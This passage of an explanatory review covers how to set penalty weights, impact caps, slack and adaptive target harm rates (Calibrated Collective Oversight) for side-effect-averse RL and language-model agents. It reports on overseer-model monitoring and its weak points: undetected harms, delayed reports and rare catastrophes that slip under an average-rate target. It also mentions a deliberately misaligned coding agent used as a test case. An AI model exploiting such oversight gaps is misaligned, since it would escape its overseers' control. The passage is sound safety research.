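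The SafeLife project published another sweep in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*. In pattern removal, changing the penalty weight made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, the agents quickly became worse at the task but still caused side effects. Those fell to almost zero only at higher weights, when the agents had given up on the task.

An agent that always found its best plan would never give up task reward without lowering its penalty. The poor results at intermediate weights therefore suggest that the agents were failing to learn, or that the penalty in training didn't match the side-effect score.

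The project also combined performance and safety into a single score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

In pattern creation, every agent in the sweep scored below 0, which is the score of an agent that stands still for all 1,000 steps. Applying the formula to the 2019 results for creation without spawners also gives negative scores, about −22 at λ = 0 and −5 at λ = 1. However, the formula has its own weight for side effects, and if that weight were 170 instead of 200, the 2019 agent at λ = 1 would score slightly above 0. The navigation agents caused less damage at higher penalties, but none reliably learned to walk through the yellow patterns, which recover, and avoid the green ones, which don't.

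In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) tried a different kind of penalty in SafeLife. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then penalized a second agent for choosing actions differently from the first. Here too the results depended strongly on the weight, and agents with few side effects often did almost nothing. Miret and colleagues reported the settings that looked best in their judgement and called for future work to map the whole trade-off.

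### Raising the weight during training

AUP did better in Turner and colleagues' 2020 SafeLife experiments. They used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a network that had learned to compress images of the game into one number, and raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 as the agent trained. On an easy creation task, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. It became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. The researchers didn't test final values below 0.1, so the results don't show the lower end of the usable range.

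Raising the penalty weight λ reverses the usual search and has a different purpose. Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to learn the task first and then look for ways to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. If the penalty is too strong too early, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The agent can be careless at low weights only because it is training in a game.

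*RLVP* found a similar problem in language-model agents that learned by comparing several attempts at the same task. When every attempt fails, they all earn the same task reward, and only the penalty distinguishes them. Training then favours the attempts with the fewest violations, which the agent can achieve most easily by not acting. With the penalty as the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every run. The full method also rewarded the agent for following the rules, began with a few demonstrations, and phased out the penalty once the agent complied.

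An agent may be idle during the search because the penalty weight λ is too high for any useful plan, or because the agent faced the penalty before it learned the task. In the second case, a designer who lowers λ could skip a value that would have worked with a slower increase.

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easy creation task, then used the same settings on three other tasks. The table compares AUP with an agent trained without a penalty.

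| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy creation (used for tuning) | higher | 28% |
| Easy removal | about the same | about 75% |
| Creation with more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Creation with spawners | 111% | 39% |

Side effects fell on all three new tasks, which is encouraging for tuning λ once and reusing it. But the size of the reduction varied a lot, and reward fell on one task. Some of the variation may be due to chance. With the same settings on the easy creation task, 28% of the side effects remained in this comparison and just over half remained in the sweep. The results in Turner and colleagues' data also seem to depend on which levels the game generates.

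They also tested a penalty much like Wainwright and Eckersley's at λ = 1, the weight that had looked best in 2019. On the task of creation with spawners, that agent usually earned no reward, while AUP earned more than the agent without a penalty. This suggests that the deviation measure matters at least as much as the weight. If the 2019 agent without a penalty had improved by the same proportions as AUP did on this task, its combined score would have risen from about −15 to 29. The comparison is rough because AUP was trained and tested on the same small sets of levels, whereas the 2019 agents were tested on new ones.

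### Changing conditions and newer agents

A weight that works may stop working when the environment changes. Overman and Bayati (2026) built a grid world with seasons, in which an agent crosses a field and harms any animals in the cells it enters. Animals are common in summer and rare in winter. They ran AUP with the weight λ fixed at 0.2 for 70 steps in each season. In summer, the agent caused 88 units of harm and stood still for up to 24 steps at a time. In winter, when moving was safer, it stood still for up to 33 steps and visited only 19 cells. The results illustrate how a weight can be too low in one season and too high in the next, though they come from single runs in a world designed to show the problem.

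The SafeLife agents were small networks that trained for a few million steps, and even without a penalty they completed less than half of the creation task. Today's agents are far more capable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks and found that they reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. A sweep of penalty weights on agents like these could show how much of SafeLife's abrupt trade-off came from poor learning.

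*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) provides two points on such a curve. Its language-model agents could do favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share of favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of requests the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. This trade-off is much gentler than in SafeLife, but the penalty targeted a harm that the researchers had identified in advance. Two settings also can't show where a stronger penalty would make the agents stop helping.

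## Setting a limit or a target rate of harm instead

A penalty weight sets how much task performance an agent gives up to avoid each unit of impact, but a designer usually cares about the total impact. The designer can instead decide how much impact, lost performance or harm is acceptable, and derive the weight from that.

### A limit on impact

With a cap on impact, the agent picks the plan with the most task reward among those that stay within the cap. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight λ implies such a cap, and that λ is the cap's Lagrange multiplier. This multiplier is the penalty per unit of impact at which an agent with no cap would have exactly as much impact as the cap allows.

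Suppose a plant's controller earns 10 points from the first kilogram of waste it releases, 8 from the second, 6 from the third, 4 from the fourth and 2 from the fifth. Under a limit of 3 kg, it stops after the third. A penalty of 5 points per kilogram has the same effect, because the fourth kilogram would earn only 4 points. If the plant's product doubles in value, the designer has to raise the penalty to between 8 and 12 points per kilogram to keep releases at 3 kg, but the limit doesn't have to change.

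Weights and limits give the same result here because each kilogram earns less than the one before. They stop doing so when returns rise, as in the previous section's three-plan example. If the catastrophe there has an impact of 1.5, no weight selects the reasonable plan. A cap of 1, the reasonable plan's impact, does select it, because the cap rules out the catastrophe and the agent prefers a utility of 0.6 to none.

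The cap has to apply to each outcome, not just to the average. Otherwise, an agent that can choose at random could cause the catastrophe with probability 2/3 and do nothing the rest of the time. Its average impact would be exactly 1 and its average utility would be 0.67, higher than the reasonable plan's 0.6.

To set a cap, a designer needs to know roughly how much impact reasonable plans and catastrophes have, but doesn't need to know their utility. A cap can't make up for a poor deviation measure, though. In the chemical plant, a cap of 20 kg rules out the clean reaction, which releases 30 kg of oxygen, and allows the toxic one, which releases 10 kg. A cap also gives an agent no reason to avoid impact below it, so the agent may still break a vase to finish a second sooner. A designer could discourage this by combining the cap with a small penalty weight.

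### A limit on lost task performance

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, limit the loss of task performance rather than the amount of harm. The designer chooses how much expected task reward the agent may give up, called the slack, and the agent minimizes side effects within that limit.

The best plan in the three-plan example has a utility of 1. With a slack of 0.4, the agent may choose any plan with a utility of at least 0.6, and it chooses the reasonable plan because that one has the least impact. It makes the same choice with any slack from 0.4 to just under 1, whether the catastrophe has an impact of 1.5 or 10. With a slack below 0.4, the agent causes the catastrophe, and with a slack of 1 it does nothing.

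In a longer version of the work, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein explain that they avoided a weighted sum because it has the familiar problems of units and tuning and may not guarantee any level of task performance.

The method calculates the smallest slack that avoids every known side effect. The agent first finds its best plan for the task alone, then removes all the actions that cause side effects and plans again. The slack is the difference in expected reward between the two plans. If no plan remains after the actions are removed, the side effects are unavoidable, and a person has to choose the slack.

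One of their test domains is a grid where a car drives past puddles. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle has a side-effect penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose the only route takes 20 moves and crosses three puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian. Ignoring discounting, the fastest trip costs 20 and has a penalty of 20. Slowing down at every puddle raises the cost to 23, so avoiding the whole penalty requires a slack of 3. If the designer allows a slack of only 1, the car slows down at the puddle beside the pedestrian, which halves the penalty to 10.

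In Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments, the calculated slack was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. They then tried slacks from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. The side-effect penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the cost of the task barely changed. A weighted-sum agent did poorly when it had to learn which actions were harmful but much better with a perfect model of the harm, so its poor results weren't due only to the weight.

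The agent will give up all of its slack, the share of the task's value it is allowed to lose, for even a small reduction in the expected penalty. In one example, giving up 25% of the task's value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and giving up 50% removes it. An agent with a slack of 50% gives up the second 25% to avoid those 3 units, a trade the user may not want.

The method also puts the task first, and Saisubramanian and colleagues intend it only for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. The agent has to learn about these side effects from human feedback or by exploring, so the method, unlike a general impact penalty, does nothing about harms that nobody has noticed yet.

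### Adjusting the weight after every step

In Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), a method by Overman and Bayati, the designer chooses a target rate of harm, α, and software adjusts λ while the agent is working.

At each step, the agent gives every available action a utility score. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score the same actions for safety or other qualities. One action is the baseline, a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty resembles AUP's, but it compares overseers' scores instead of the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

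penalty(action) = sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of the baseline|

Suppose two overseers score the baseline 9 and 8, and another action 4 and 8. The penalty is 5, so a λ of 0.5 takes 2.5 points off the action's utility. As in AUP, the absolute value means an action also incurs a penalty if the overseers like it better than the baseline.

The agent takes the action with the highest utility after the penalty. The software then observes the loss, a number from 0 for no harm to 1 for a full violation, and updates the weight:

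new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, a violation raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.09, and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten is a violation. If violations are more common than that, λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious.

The rule comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, although λ has the opposite sign in their general theory, where a higher value means bolder decisions. They tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing an area full of pedestrians, whose movements came from recorded video. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot's planner favoured keeping its distance. The robot avoided collisions when η was large enough for the planner to react to people nearby, but it hit people when η was close to zero. The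 designer therefore still has to choose η, even though the rule sets λ.

### How quickly the rate approaches the target

Adding up the updates shows why the rule works. Over n steps, λ changes by η times the difference between the total loss and αn. Rearranging gives:

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηn)

The average can therefore stay well above α only if λ keeps rising. But the previous section mentioned Overman and Bayati's proof that some weight is high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. Call this weight λ_safe. If the baseline is harmless, there are no losses at or above λ_safe, so λ starts to fall again. The last violation can take λ past λ_safe by at most η, which gives the bound:

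average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − starting λ)/η + 1)/n

Besides the earlier conditions for such a weight to exist, the proof assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, that the software observes each loss exactly and immediately, and that λ starts at most η above λ_safe. It assumes nothing about which situations the agent meets, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

Suppose λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 1, η is 0.1 and α is 0.10. After n steps, the excess over α is at most (1/0.1 + 1)/n = 11/n. The bound on the rate of harm is therefore 10% + 11% = 21% after 100 steps and 10% + 1% = 11% after 1,100 steps.

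Overman and Bayati show with a simple example that the early excess can occur. The agent can take a harmless baseline action or a harmful one that earns 1 point more and has a penalty of 1. With the same settings, the agent causes harm 12 times in a row before λ passes 1. It then causes harm on every tenth step, for 20 violations in the first 100 steps.

A higher starting weight reduces the excess. If λ starts at λ_safe, the bound after 100 steps is 11% instead of 21%. As in the manual search, starting higher takes more time, because λ falls by only 0.01 per clean step and needs 50 such steps to get from 1 to 0.5.

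The start-up period also depends on how heavily the overseers penalize harmful actions. If no action beats the baseline by more than 10 points of utility, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least 10, a weight of 1 is enough to prevent harm. If the overseers barely notice some harmful actions and give them a penalty of only 0.5, the agent may need a weight of 20. The software will reach that weight only after many more violations, and harmless actions that the overseers find unusual will then incur large penalties too.

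### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The agent, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually chose among about five actions. Five overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

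Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 judged which of 13 kinds of violation each action involved. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent wasn't penalized for violations it couldn't avoid. For each setting and game, Overman and Bayati did 10 runs of 100 steps, starting with λ at 0 and using a step size of 0.1.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
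|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, much closer than the bound guarantees after only 100 steps. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target did not reduce the reward, and Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical play and high reward often coincide there. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the reward by 21%. A 5% target reduced it by about 27% in both games.

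With a 15% target, the highest weight in a run averaged 0.49 in the first game and 0.71 in the second. With a 5% target, the averages were 0.82 and 0.89. A fixed weight would probably have needed tuning for each game and target, whereas CCO used the same settings throughout.

However, the same judge, Sonnet 4.5, chose the baseline and decided whether the agent had committed a violation. The results therefore show that CCO can control the rate of violations that Sonnet 4.5 recognizes, which may differ from the rate that people would find. Since the judge assessed every action in advance, a simpler agent could have chosen the highest-scoring action among those with the fewest violations. That agent would have had a violation rate of zero by this measure, and probably more reward than the agent that always took the baseline. Overman and Bayati didn't include such an agent in the comparison.

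In another experiment, CCO kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent's rate of harmful work close to the target, at some cost in completed tasks.

### Comparison with a fixed weight

The same paper included the grid world with seasons, where AUP with a fixed λ of 0.2 was too bold in summer and too cautious in winter. Overman and Bayati ran CCO there with a target of 22.5% and the same starting arrangements of animals.

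| Season | Method | Harm | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | AUP, λ = 0.2 | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | CCO | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | AUP, λ = 0.2 | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | CCO | 55 | 12 | 36 |

CCO did less harm in summer and moved around more in winter, as its designers intended. But it did more total harm than AUP over the two seasons, 116 compared with 107. The target limits how many steps cause any harm, so a step that harms five animals counts the same as a step that harms one. Overman and Bayati consider the extra harm in winter a reasonable tradeoff for more exploration.

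They also compared the methods over five episodes of 1,000 steps each, at nearly equal violation rates of 22.5% for AUP and 22.9% for CCO. CCO earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP. Its violation rate also varied much less between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for AUP. These longer runs are better evidence for adjusting the weight than the short ones, but the world still suits the method because its dangers change slowly enough for λ to adjust.

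### When the guarantee is weak

The software can't respond to harm that nobody detects. If a judge misses half of all violations at random, λ settles when the judge detects violations in one in ten steps, although the true rate is two in ten. Random errors that cancel out do less damage, and their effect fades over time, as does the effect of late reports. If reports arrive up to 20 steps late, the bound is 20 percentage points higher over 100 steps but less than 2 points higher over 1,100.

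λ also rises only after harm has happened. In the earlier example, the bound allows 11 violations beyond the target, however low the target is. With α at zero, the agent could still cause harm 10 times before λ reached 1. After that, λ would never fall, and the agent might never do anything useful again.

Overman and Bayati accept that CCO is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. In the example, a single catastrophe would raise λ by only 0.09, and nine steps without harm would undo the increase.

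The rule controls an average, so it can also fail the same way as a cap on average impact. Suppose the agent faces the three-plan choice at every step, the catastrophe has an impact of 1.5, and the penalty equals the impact. λ hovers around 0.67, and the agent switches between doing nothing and causing the catastrophe. With a 10% target, it causes the catastrophe on about one step in ten and never chooses the reasonable plan.

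A long safe period can make the agent less careful. In the general version of the algorithm, 100 steps without a violation take λ from 0 to −1, and a negative weight rewards actions that the overseers find unusual. It would then take 12 violations to bring λ back above zero. A designer can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, as Overman and Bayati did in one experiment, and the bound still holds.

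The approach also depends on having a safe baseline. Lekeufack and colleagues note that a safe option may not exist, and that finding one requires domain knowledge. In the earlier highway example, raising λ would make a crash more likely. Even in the grid world, standing still may cause harm, because an animal can appear in the agent's cell.

Someone has to choose α. *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, a forum post about AI systems that deliberately stop short of maximizing their objective, argues that there is no principled way to choose how cautious such a system should be, because the best setting in one possible world may be disastrous in another and the designer may not know which world the system is in. A target rate is easier to discuss than a weight, because people can say whether they would accept one violation in ten steps. They also need to know how often the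 agent acts and what counts as a violation. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day can meet a 10% target while committing 100 violations. The judge in the text games counted a killing as one violation, the same as trespassing.
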